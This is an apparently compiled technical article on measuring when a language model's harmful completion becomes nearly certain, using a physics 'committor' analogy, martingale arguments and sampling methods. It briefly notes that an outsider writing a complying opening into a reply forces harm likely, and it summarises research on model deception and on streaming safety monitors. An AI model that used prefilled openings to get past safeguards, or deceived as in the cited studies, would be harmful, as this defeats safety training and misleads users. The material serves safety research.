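# Locating the point of no return in a harmful language model completion

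## What does it mean for a completion to become committed?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer in small pieces, from left to right. A harmful answer therefore starts as text that could still have ended safely, and its first few words are often harmless. As the model writes more, the harmful ending goes from possible to likely, then to nearly certain. The point of no return is the place in the text where it becomes nearly certain. Most of the research that helps to locate this point dates from 2024 or later, but the central idea comes from older research on molecules, which asked when a folding protein or a reacting chemical becomes certain to end in one state rather than another.

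### How a model writes, and how it refuses

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt (the user's request) and the text it has written so far. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The full reply is the completion, and the part written so far is the prefix. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) could therefore treat a language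 model as a random process of the kind statistical physicists study.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the procedure samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which removes chance. Under ordinary sampling, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

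A refusal is a reply that declines the request, usually with an apology in its first words. Models learn to refuse in safety training, which follows the long initial training on predicting text. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) describes the two standard methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for diverging far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods grade whole answers rather than single tokens.

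A judge must also decide which completions count as harmful. The judge may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used GPT-4 to grade answers to 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained their own judge because commercial moderation services would have been too slow and expensive for the number of completions they had to label. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, avoided this problem by studying deception in settings where a program can check the facts. In one of them, a card game, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, and the completion counts as deceptive if the announcement does not match the cards.

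### The committor

Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule with two stable shapes, A and B. *Local and global perspectives on diffusion maps* calls it a common toy problem for simulation methods, because two twist angles along its backbone are enough to tell the shapes apart. The molecule jiggles in shape A for a long time and occasionally flips to B. The flip is quick compared with the wait, so nearly all of a simulation shows nothing of interest. Researchers call such transitions rare events.

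Partway through a twist, the molecule's atoms are at positions x. Random thermal motion will carry the molecule on to B or back to A. Nobody can say which, but the committor, q(x), gives the probability that the molecule, starting from x, reaches B before A. *Computing the Committor with the Committor* (Kang, Trizio and Parrinello, 2024) credits the function to the mathematician Kolmogorov. The value of q is close to 0 deep inside A and close to 1 deep inside B. Configurations with q near 1/2 make up the transition state, from which the molecule is about as likely to go forward as back.

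The direct way to measure q is to run many simulations from the same configuration, with different randomness in each, and calculate the share that reach B first. This takes a lot of computation, but it measures progress by where the system goes next rather than by how it looks. The difference matters even for alanine dipeptide. The usual pair of angles separates the molecule's two shapes well, but Kang and colleagues found that it doesn't describe the transition state properly, because a third angle also affects which way the molecule goes. A reaction coordinate is chemists' term for a simple measured quantity meant to track progress from A to B, and a good one has to follow q.

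### The same quantity for text

In the language-model version the configuration x becomes the prompt together with the prefix. B is the set of finished completions that the judge marks harmful, and A is all the others. A completion ends only once, so the words "before it reaches A" drop out and a plain conditional probability remains:

q(prompt, prefix) = P(the judge marks the finished completion harmful | prompt, prefix)

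A completion is committed to harm when its commitment probability, q, is close to 1, and committed to safety when q is close to 0. The exact cutoffs are a matter of convention. The value of q depends on the model, the sampling settings, and the judge.

A prefix can have a high q without containing anything harmful. Merrill and Srivastava make the same point about deception, that a sentence matters because holding it fixed changes the probabilities of what follows, whether or not the sentence is itself deceptive. Commitment in this sense describes the distribution of continuations the model would produce from that prefix, and does not imply that the model has decided anything.

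A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a user sends a harmful request and the reply can open in only two ways. With probability 0.98 the model opens with a refusal. Refusals occasionally unravel, and from this opening one completion in a thousand ends up harmful, so q = 0.001. With probability 0.02 the model opens by complying, and from there q = 0.90. Before the model has written anything, q is the average of the two values, weighted by how often each opening occurs:

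q(start) = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.00098 + 0.018 ≈ 0.019

The first step of a completion moves q from 0.019 either down to 0.001, if the model refuses, or up to 0.90, if it starts to comply. The rise to 0.90 is a commitment jump. The model starts by complying only one time in fifty, but about 95% of harmful completions begin this way. Halving the chance of that opening would cut q at the start to about 0.010, whereas preventing every refusal from later turning harmful would only cut it to 0.018.

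A single test can easily miss the risk in this example. One sampled reply will be safe about 98 times in 100, and even a hundred independent replies have roughly a 15% chance of including no harmful one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in practice. It tested four small open-weight models, none of which produced a harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and then added up the probability of the harmful continuations among the likelier branches. The total was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, some fifty times as much.

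### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A process is Markov if its future depends only on its present state and not on how it got there. Text generation meets this condition exactly, because the state includes all the text so far. Kapoor and colleagues model it as a Markov chain whose states are the prompt plus the prefix and whose transition probabilities are the model's next-token probabilities. Chemists usually can't count on having such a complete state. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* explains that in many reactions the true committor depends on the velocities of the atoms as well as their positions, so a committor computed from positions alone can miss part of what determines the outcome. A prefix leaves out nothing comparable, since the text also determines the model's internal activations, though those activations may make q easier to read off.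 The prefix must be complete, however, so if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning belongs to the state even if the user never sees it.

Other parts of the physics do not carry over. A molecule can move from A towards B and back many times, passing through similar configurations each time. Text only gets longer, so a model that begins to comply and then retracts does not return to an earlier state. The retraction is added to the existing text, forming a new, longer prefix. The possible completions form a tree, and the model follows one path down it without backtracking.

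It follows that prefixes have no equilibrium distribution. Transition path theory is the main mathematical account of how systems cross from A to B. *Detailed Insight into the Chignolin Folding Process from Maximally Informative Low-Resolution Representations* gives a form of the theory for protein folding, which assumes that the system has an equilibrium distribution, would eventually sample all of it if left running, and at equilibrium makes each move as often as its reverse. Language models meet none of these assumptions, so formulas that rely on them can't be applied directly. For example, the method of Kang and colleagues finds q by minimising its average squared gradient over the equilibrium distribution. Prefixes have no such distribution, and q has no gradient over them because they are discrete. The definition of q still applies, as does the direct method of starting many runs from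 one state and counting how they end.

Because a completion advances in discrete steps, it can also get from A to B without passing through a prefix where q is near 1/2, whereas a molecule that moves by continuous diffusion must pass through configurations where q is 1/2. In the two-branch example, q rises from 0.019 to 0.90 in one step, and no prefix has a q near 1/2. Some harmful completions may therefore have no transition state in the chemist's sense.

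Even when a prefix with q near 1/2 exists, the model may hardly ever write it. Chemists have the same problem with transition states. Kang and colleagues object that the usual definition includes configurations of such high energy that the molecule practically never visits them, so they weight configurations by how likely they are. For text, the distinction is between on-policy prefixes, which the model sampled itself, and off-policy prefixes, which came from another source. If an outsider writes the complying opening into the model's reply, q is immediately 0.90, however rarely the model would have produced that opening itself.

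A deeper difference is that harmfulness is a matter of judgement, so two reasonable judges define different functions q for the same model. In a simulation, a researcher defines the regions A and B by measurable quantities such as angles. The choice of boundary affects the answer there too, but two researchers who use the same boundary will agree about where a given molecule is.

Some papers make text fit the physical picture by assumption. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever tokens come after it. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that once a model has produced a refusal, it either stops or remains in a refusing state permanently. Together, these assumptions give text something like the stable shapes A and B, regions where q is exactly 0 or exactly 1 before the completion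 has ended. Neither assumption follows from the definition of q. The refusing opening in the example breaks the second because its q is 0.001 rather than 0. The first could also fail, since a strict judge might well rate a completion harmless if it starts badly and then withdraws everything useful.

### One quantity under many names

Several groups have defined this probability in the past two years, mostly in the vocabulary of their own fields. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also defines it, using the value function from reinforcement learning, which gives the expected reward from the current state onwards. The reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and is given only when the response is finished. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same construction for a purpose unrelated to harm, which is to estimate whether a half-written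 solution is worth continuing.

| Name | Work | What it measures | Relation to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expected harm | Young | Expected harm score of the finished text, given its first t tokens | Equal to q if the score is always 0 or 1 |
| Safety risk | Huang and colleagues | Probability of an unsafe full response after k tokens | Equal to q |
| Prefix value function | *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* | Probability that the finished response is safe | Equal to 1 − q |
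| Harmful reachability | Kapoor and colleagues | Total probability of harmful continuations of a prompt within L tokens | q before the first token, with a length limit |
| Hitting probability | *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* | Probability that the chain ever enters a harmful state | Equal to q if harmful states are permanent |
| Counterfactual deception rate | Merrill and Srivastava | Share of sampled continuations that end deceptively | Estimate of q, with deception in place of harm |
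| Continuation value | *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* | Chance that a prefix leads to a correct answer | The same construction, with correctness in place of harm |

These quantities are similar enough that a theorem about one usually holds for the others, but numerical results need to be compared more carefully. Young allows harm scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so an expected score of 0.5 can mean either even odds of a very harmful answer, which leaves the ending uncertain, or the certainty of a moderately harmful one. Merrill and Srivastava measure at the ends of sentences in the model's reasoning, so their commitment profile (the curve of the probability against position in the text) cannot show which token within a sentence changed the probability. Deception in a card game may well also set in at a different point from compliance with a dangerous request.

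No published study appears to have computed a "committor" under that name for harmful completions. The closest work from physics is by Dorman and colleagues, who applied transition path sampling, a standard technique for rare molecular events, to a small model that writes children's stories. Their procedure cuts an existing completion at some token, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual text. They used it to estimate how often the model produces stories that are very hard to read. This measures the probability of a rare ending over all completions from a fixed prompt, not the token at which a given story became committed to that ending.

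*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) uses the same word for another kind of generative model, diffusion models that predict how proteins and the molecules they bind fit together. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a structure emerges, and they settle the structure's broad features within a narrow stretch of that process. Hasyim proposes measuring this with committors, which give the probability that a partly denoised structure ends in a given state, but leaves the measurement to future work.

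## Where along the completion does the point of no return lie?

Researchers who work with the commitment probability q choose different places on its curve as the point of commitment. An invented profile shows how far apart the choices can lie. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer of nine sentences, and q takes these values as it goes:

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
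|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

The first harmful detail appears in sentence 7. After sentence 8, nothing the model could still write would change the judge's verdict.

### Several answers for one completion

The largest jump comes at sentence 2, which raises q by 0.36. Merrill and Srivastava count any rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next as a commitment. Looking for the largest jump helps to find a cause, because it identifies the sentence that did most to change the outcome. It does not show that the outcome is settled, since slightly more than half of all continuations still end safely after sentence 2. Some profiles also climb only in small steps. Depending on the model, between 42% and 84% of Merrill and Srivastava's deceptive traces contained no rise above 0.3. Which jump is largest also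 depends on the scale. In relative terms it is the one at sentence 1, which multiplies q by six, while sentence 2 multiplies it by four.

Another candidate is the first prefix with q above 1/2, which here ends with sentence 3. Chemists call this the transition state, and in chemistry it is often close to a point of no return. *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish* (Breebaart, Lazzeri and colleagues, 2025) explains that a committor usually stays very low near the starting state, rises steeply around 1/2, then slowly approaches 1. When the energy barrier between the states is more than about ten times the thermal energy, the curve is practically a step, and few configurations have values between 1/2 and nearly 1. The curve need not be this steep for text. After sentence 3 of the invented answer, 43% of continuations still end safely, and sentence 4 brings q back down to 0.41.

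A binary search can also miss the earliest prefix above 1/2 if the profile crosses 1/2 more than once. Merrill and Srivastava begin with such a search, which tests a prefix near the middle and then discards one side. If it tests sentence 4 first, it finds 0.41, looks only at later sentences, and returns sentence 5.

A stricter rule puts the point of no return where q first reaches 1 − ε, with ε being the share of safe endings we tolerate. With ε = 0.05, that is sentence 6. This rule comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "no return", though the choice of ε is a convention. Setting ε to zero would rarely work, because a safe ending nearly always remains possible. The function that produces a model's token probabilities gives every token at least a tiny chance, as Young points out. The same holds for harmful endings when q is near zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*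 (2026) reports requests for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

Young's harm horizon has no tolerance. It is the smallest number of tokens, k, such that the first k tokens of every completion the model might write for a given prompt fix that completion's harm score. In the invented answer, the verdict becomes fixed at sentence 8, but the horizon for the prompt could be later. If even one kind of completion stays undecided until its last sentence, the horizon extends to that sentence. In the two-branch example from the previous section, the horizon lies beyond the first token because neither opening completely settles the outcome.

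The point of no return may be better described as a window than as a single point, because commitment can be gradual. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, study critical windows, short stretches of the generation process in which a feature of the final output appears. In the invented answer, the window would run roughly from sentence 2 to sentence 6. A system that has to act during generation would still need a threshold.

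Only the two threshold definitions can be applied to an unfinished answer. The largest jump can't be identified until the answer ends, because a larger one may still come, and the harm horizon depends on completions the model never wrote. The 1 − ε threshold best fits the phrase "point of no return", and the mathematics of q gives it a guarantee.

### Why q has no drift of its own

A mathematician calls a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Young proves that expected harm has this property, and for q the proof is short:

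1. The model must write some next token v (an end marker counts as one), and it writes v with probability P(v | prefix).
2. The chance of a harmful ending is therefore a sum over all possible tokens: the probability of each token, times the chance of a harmful ending once that token is in place.
3. That second chance is, by definition, the value of q for the longer prefix.

In symbols:

q(prefix) = Σ P(v | prefix) × q(prefix + v)

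The right-hand side is the average of the next value of q, weighted by each token's probability. The same rule holds for molecules. *Reactive Flux Matching* (2026) uses the fact that the committor is harmonic, meaning the molecule's motion between A and B leaves the average value of q unchanged.

So any possible rise in q must be balanced by possible falls. In the two-branch example, q starts at 0.019. It rises by 0.881 with probability 0.02 and falls by 0.018 with probability 0.98, and multiplying each change by its probability gives about 0.0176 in both cases. When q starts low, large rises have to be rare and small falls common.

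The guarantee for the 1 − ε threshold follows from the definition of q. When a completion first reaches q = 0.95, it has at most a 5% chance of ending safely, so at most 5% of the completions that ever reach 0.95 will end safely. At exactly q = 1/2, half of the completions still end safely, so that crossing is a transition state rather than a point of no return.

The martingale property also limits how often completions reach a threshold at all. Let r be the chance that a completion starting at q ever reaches a level c. These completions alone contribute at least r × c to the total chance of harm, and that total is q. Hence

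r ≤ q / c

From q = 0.019, the chance of ever reaching 0.5 is at most 0.038, and the chance of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 0.02. In the two-branch example, the actual chance of reaching 0.5 is only about 0.02, because the complying opening jumps straight to 0.90. The limit is exact only when completions reach the threshold without overshooting it.

The same argument applies to 1 − q, so once q reaches 0.95, the chance that it ever falls back to 0.5 is at most 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%.

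All of this assumes that the model samples its own text, so the limit of 0.038 gives no protection against someone who writes the complying opening into the reply.

### How much each token contributes

Since q has no drift, each token's effect on it is a kind of surprise, and Young uses this to divide the uncertainty about harm among the tokens. Let q(t) be the commitment probability after t tokens. Each change, q(t) − q(t − 1), averages zero whatever came before it, so the changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Young calls the expected squared change at position t the harm information of that position:

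I(t) = E[(q(t) − q(t − 1))²]

The sum of the harm information over all positions equals the variance of the final verdict. For a yes-or-no judge, this variance is q(0) × (1 − q(0)), where q(0) is the value of q before the first token.

In the two-branch example, the total is 0.019 × 0.981, or about 0.0186. The first token contributes 0.02 × 0.881² + 0.98 × 0.018², or about 0.0158, which is 85% of the total. Later tokens contribute the remaining 0.0028, with about 0.0018 from answers that begin by complying but may still end safely and about 0.0010 from refusals that may still turn harmful.

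Because the total variance is fixed, it also limits the number of large jumps. Each jump of 0.3 or more in either direction uses at least 0.09 of the variance, so a prompt with q(0) = 0.019 can produce at most 0.21 such jumps per completion on average. Even at q(0) = 0.5, where the variance is largest, the average is below three.

The harm horizon is the position after which the harm information is zero. If the first k tokens settle the verdict, q cannot change afterwards and every later I(t) is zero. Conversely, if every later I(t) is zero, q is constant from position k to the end, where it equals the verdict, so it must already equal the verdict at k. Young also proves that tokens beyond the horizon receive no training signal from the harm score.

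Harm information is an average over everything the model might write, so a low value at some position can hide a token that matters greatly in a few unusual completions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more local measure. It also defines q, under the name "prefix value function", then divides the answer into stretches and considers the variance of q at the end of the next stretch, given a particular prefix. Averaged over prefixes, this variance is the harm information of the stretch. For a single prefix, it separates two cases that q alone does not distinguish. A prefix with q = 0.4 may be followed by a stretch that moves q to either 0.05 or 0.95, or by a long passage that leaves q unchanged.

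Young also notes that counting in tokens has a limit, because harm depends on meaning. A model might settle on harmful content early while many wordings are still possible, so the position at which the tokens determine the verdict may differ from the position at which the meaning does. Conversations add another complication, since a model that partly complies in one turn may refuse in the next.

### Why harmful completions always appear to drift towards harm

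A completion that ends harmfully starts with q below 1 and finishes with q = 1, so its profile must rise overall. The average of many such profiles must rise too, even though the average over all completions is flat. Someone who looks only at harmful answers could easily mistake this rise for a tendency of the model to move towards harm as it writes.

Bayes' rule shows where the apparent slide comes from. Among completions that will end harmfully, token v follows a prefix with probability

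P(v | prefix) × q(prefix + v) / q(prefix)

Tokens that raise q are thus over-represented in harmful completions by exactly the factor by which they raise it. This is why the complying opening in the two-branch example, though rare overall, begins nearly all harmful completions. After one token, q averages 0.85 in completions that end harmfully and 0.003 in those that end safely. It still averages 0.019 over all completions.

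The same effect is well known for molecules. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that trajectories selected because they reached B behave as if an extra force, proportional to the gradient of log q, had pushed them towards B. Without this selection, the molecule's trajectories show no such force.

Harm information determines the exact height of the selected curve. Among harmful completions, the average of q after t tokens is

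q(0) + [I(1) + I(2) + … + I(t)] / q(0)

The curve rises fastest where the tokens carry the most information about the outcome. An average over only harmful answers can therefore still show where commitment tends to happen, but its upward slope is not evidence of a tendency in the model.

Both main experimental designs begin with selected texts. Merrill and Srivastava look for the crossing of 1/2 in traces that ended deceptively. Li and colleagues take texts that have a certain property, cut off the end, let the model write a new one, and check whether the property returns. This selection doesn't bias the estimate for an individual prefix, because the new endings are ordinary samples, but averaging over the chosen prefixes gives a biased estimate of the model's general behaviour.

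Merrill and Srivastava partly avoid the problem by keeping one honest trace for every deceptive one, so their data also include cases where q falls. But an equal split is still unrepresentative when one outcome is rare. In the two-branch example, the average q after the first token would be 0.43 in an equal mixture of harmful and safe completions, more than twenty times the true average. The two groups need to be weighted by how often each occurs.

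A similar mistake can occur in training safety filters. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) built StreamGuard, a filter that reads answers as a model writes them. They object to giving every prefix the label of the finished answer, because this would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful reply. They instead train it to predict the average harm score of several sampled continuations, which estimates q when each score is 0 or 1.

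### What the location depends on

The point of no return depends on the model, the sampling settings and the judge, because q depends on them. The length limit and the unit of text can also change where it falls.

The same prefix can have very different values of q under different models, and Kavumba and colleagues found that this difference affects the filters they trained. A filter built using only continuations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9% for one built using only continuations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their main version uses continuations from four models.

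The location of the point of no return depends on the sampling settings. In the two-branch example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the two opening probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The probability of the complying opening drops from 0.02 to about 0.0004. If everything after the opening stayed the same, q at the start would fall from 0.019 to about 0.0014. Under greedy decoding, q is already 0 or 1 before the first token, and the point of no return lies in the prompt. Top-p, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, can also remove every remaining route to a safe ending and make q exactly 1 early. Reports therefore need to give their settings precisely. Merrill and Srivastava state a temperature of 0.7 in their main text and 0.5 in an appendix, each as the setting they used to build their data, so it is unclear which temperature their profiles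 apply to.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. When the classifier is used as the judge, switching from loose to strict mode can only raise q, so it never moves a threshold crossing to a later position. Which mode is more accurate depends on the test set. On the Aegis test prompts, the largest classifier scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a 100-point accuracy measure (F1). On a set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets had used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

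The safety oracle in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* labels text only up to a maximum length, so an answer that would have turned harmful after that point counts as safe. The paper assumes that harm is permanent, in which case a longer limit can only raise q, but a longer limit can also lower q if a later retraction can make an answer safe again.

The location of the largest jump can change when a researcher switches from sentences to tokens. Threshold crossings are less sensitive to this choice. A researcher who measures only at the ends of sentences may detect a crossing a few tokens late, or miss it if it is brief and falls within a sentence.

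A prefix is past the point of no return if the model, sampling as usual, will almost never reach a safe ending from it. A system that deletes a sentence or inserts a correction may well still reach one, so the point of no return depends on how the text is continued.

### Harm already written and harm still to come

A value of q near 1 can have two causes. The answer may already contain a passage that will count as harmful whatever follows, or it may still be harmless but lead to such a passage in nearly every continuation. Ending the answer at that point and giving it to the judge distinguishes the two cases. The invented answer is still harmless if it ends after sentence 6, although q is 0.96 there, and the harmful detail appears in sentence 7.

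Switching to another model partway through the completion may prevent harm that is only likely, because that likelihood depended on what the first model tended to write next. If the harmful text has already been written, even a more cautious model could only add a retraction.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* concentrates on the first kind. It assumes that harm is permanent, a convention from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed, wherever it drives afterwards. Under this convention, q in the invented answer would be 1 from sentence 7 onward. The permanent refusals in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* amount to a point of no return on the safe side.

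The Qwen3Guard Technical Report uses both kinds of evidence to label training data. Its rule selects the first token at which at least 85% of sampled continuations are unsafe or controversial and a second judge also finds the text so far unsafe by itself. The 85% threshold was chosen because it agreed well with human labels in pilot tests. The second condition was added because some models are likely to go on to harmful content whatever the current token says, so continuations alone can flag a harmless token. For example, q may have been high since the prompt, in which case the first word of the answer is already past the threshold even though it didn't change q. On the invented profile, the rule selects sentence 7.

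Kavumba and colleagues prefer to forecast. They think an answer should receive a high score once it has introduced dangerous instructions, even if it has not yet given any, because a filter that waits for explicit harm lets the user see some of it. The two approaches can mark different points in an answer, and the amount of text between those points determines how much warning a forecast can give. That may be very little. Kavumba and colleagues tested their filter on 813 unsafe answers, and annotators had marked the unsafe content as beginning in the first sentence in 91% of them.

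## How can the commitment probability be measured?

The direct way to measure q is to continue the same prefix many times and count the harmful endings. Other methods exist because a full profile takes a lot of computation and a well-trained model may produce harmful endings so rarely that none appear in the sample.

### Plain resampling

Resampling from one prefix takes three steps:

1. Put the prompt and the prefix into the model's context and leave them unchanged.
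2. Sample N continuations, each with fresh randomness, until the model stops or reaches a length limit.
3. Judge each finished completion, and divide the number of harmful ones by N.

Step 2 should use the sampling settings of the system under study. Merrill and Srivastava chose theirs to balance variety against computation. In their tests on one model, the most varied settings produced continuations averaging 558 reasoning tokens, compared with 381 for the most conservative.

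The estimate typically differs from the true q by about its standard error, √(q(1 − q)/N). This is largest at q = 1/2, where N = 50 gives √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. A jump is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is at most √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. Merrill and Srivastava's cutoff of 0.3 for a jump is about three times this maximum. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

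They also checked the error directly. For 100 short deceptive traces they drew 100 continuations at every sentence, then looked at how well smaller samples from the same pool reproduced the result:

| Continuations per prefix | Average error | Prefixes with an error of at most 0.10 | Large jumps found within one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 59.8% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 81.2% | 88.2% |
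| 50 | 0.033 | 96.0% | 94.4% |

These figures somewhat understate the error. At N = 50, half of the reference pool consists of the continuations being tested, so the error against the true q should be about 1.4 times as large.

Noise matters more when a profile has many points. If q stays at 1/2 throughout a 500-token answer, with 50 separate continuations per token, chance alone would produce an apparent rise of more than 0.3 in about half of such answers. Noise also tends to make a profile cross a threshold too early. If q stays at 0.4 for 20 prefixes, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 20 estimates will exceed 0.5. Drawing a fresh set of continuations at the apparent crossing would reveal most false crossings.

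Measuring the commitment probability at every token of a 500-token answer requires 500 prefixes and, at N = 50 continuations per prefix, 25,000 continuations. If the completions are about as long as the original answer, the continuations average 250 new tokens each, or 6.25 million in total. The judge must also read all 25,000 completions. Doubling the length of the answer quadruples the number of tokens, because both the number of prefixes and the average length of a continuation double.

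Merrill and Srivastava's dataset took 91.5 billion tokens and about six weeks on 24 GPUs, although they measured only 14 or 15 prefixes in each of 100,000 traces. Measuring at every token in 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take 625 billion tokens.

Reusing continuations can reduce this computation. Some continuations from one prefix begin with the same token as the original answer, and these are also valid samples from the next prefix. Where the model gives the original token a probability of 0.9, about 45 of 50 continuations can be reused and only about five new ones are needed. If that held at every token, the computation would fall roughly tenfold. However, the errors in neighbouring estimates would then be correlated, so one unrepresentative batch could shift a whole stretch of the profile.

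### Searching for a crossing

A researcher who only wants to know where q crosses 1/2 can run a binary search on a completion that ended harmfully, with q below 1/2 at the start and equal to 1 at the end. The researcher estimates q at the middle, keeps the earlier half if the estimate is above 1/2 and the later half otherwise, then repeats. Nine estimates are enough for a 500-token answer. At 50 continuations per estimate, that is 450 continuations, compared with 25,000 for estimating q at every token.

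Apart from sampling error, this procedure always finds a place where q goes from below 1/2 to above it, because q is always below 1/2 at one end of the remaining stretch and above 1/2 at the other. If q rises steadily, there is only one such place. Otherwise there may be several, and the search can return a later one, as it did in the invented nine-sentence answer.

Sampling error can also send the search the wrong way. If the true q at a tested prefix is 0.45, an estimate from 50 continuations will exceed 0.5 about one time in five. The search then permanently discards the later half, which may contain the real crossing.

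Merrill and Srivastava use binary search only to get a rough location. Then, in each of eight rounds, they test a prefix midway between the two neighbouring tested prefixes with the largest rise between them. This concentrates tests near the steepest part of the profile but also favours places where noise has exaggerated a rise.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) uses a more thorough search to find the tokens that most affect whether an answer is correct. The search compares the probability of a correct answer at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the difference is below a chosen threshold, it skips the stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. If the probabilities were exact, every token it returned would change the probability by at least the threshold. But it is sure to find all such tokens only if the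 probability rises or falls almost steadily. For example, it would skip a stretch that begins and ends at 0.3, even if one token inside raises the probability to 0.8 and another brings it back down.

Real profiles behave this way. The report shows a profile of GPT-4o solving a mathematics problem, with 529 continuations per token. The chance of success started at 31%. One token, which the model also had a 31% chance of choosing, made success likely, and a later token with a 12% chance of being chosen put the solution at risk again.

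The Phi-4 team searched only questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because influential tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions. A safety-trained model usually starts a harmful request with q far below 0.2. A search for commitment to harm therefore has to start from a harmful completion, and obtaining one may take more resources than any other step.

### When harmful endings are rare

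If q is 0.0001, 10,000 continuations will contain one harmful ending on average, and about 37% of the time they will contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much small samples miss. The paper compares one greedy answer with 10,000 samples for each of 313 harmful requests, across five models. With the larger sample, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

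The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives a range for q based on the number of harmful continuations in a sample. If none of 50 continuations is harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.071. If all 50 are harmful, it runs from 0.929 to 1, which does not establish that q has reached 0.95; that would take at least 72 continuations, even if all of them were harmful.

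Several methods aim to do better than counting, but most have so far measured q only before the first token:

| Method | What it returns | Where it gives a value |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Estimate of q | Any prefix |
| Bounded continuation analysis | Harmful share of the likeliest short continuations | The prompt and every prefix in a small tree |
| Sound lower bounds | A value that q cannot be below | The prompt |
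| Importance sampling | Estimate of q, efficient when q is small | The prompt |
| Transition path sampling | Distribution of a score over all completions | The prompt |

**Bounded continuation analysis.** Kapoor and colleagues replace sampling with a tree of likely continuations. At each prefix they keep the most likely next tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. They repeat this for eight tokens, which gives at most 256 branches. A language model then judges whether the text at the end of each branch is harmful, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful branches. They count the probability of discarded tokens separately, as "unknown".

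All four models gave harmless greedy answers, but their harmful totals ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a factor of about 100.

If the two most likely tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the tree's branches retain only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the total. The eight-token limit is a more serious problem for estimating q, because a judge can hardly find harmful instructions in eight tokens and must rely mostly on whether the opening looks compliant. An answer that looks compliant at first may end safely, and one that looks like a refusal may turn harmful, so the estimate could be above or below q.

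Kapoor and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the share of 100 sampled full answers that another classifier judged harmful, across 540 combinations of request and attack template for each model. The rank correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. The method therefore orders prompts by risk fairly well, but does not give a reliable value of q for any one prompt.

Once the branches have labels, working backwards through the tree gives a value for every prefix. Each prefix gets the average of the values that follow it, weighted by the token probabilities, with discarded tokens counting as zero. The tree covers only the first eight tokens, so profiling a 500-token answer would require a new tree at each prefix, or about 127,500 next-token calculations in total. That is far fewer than the 6.25 million for resampling, but each tree would still look only eight tokens ahead.

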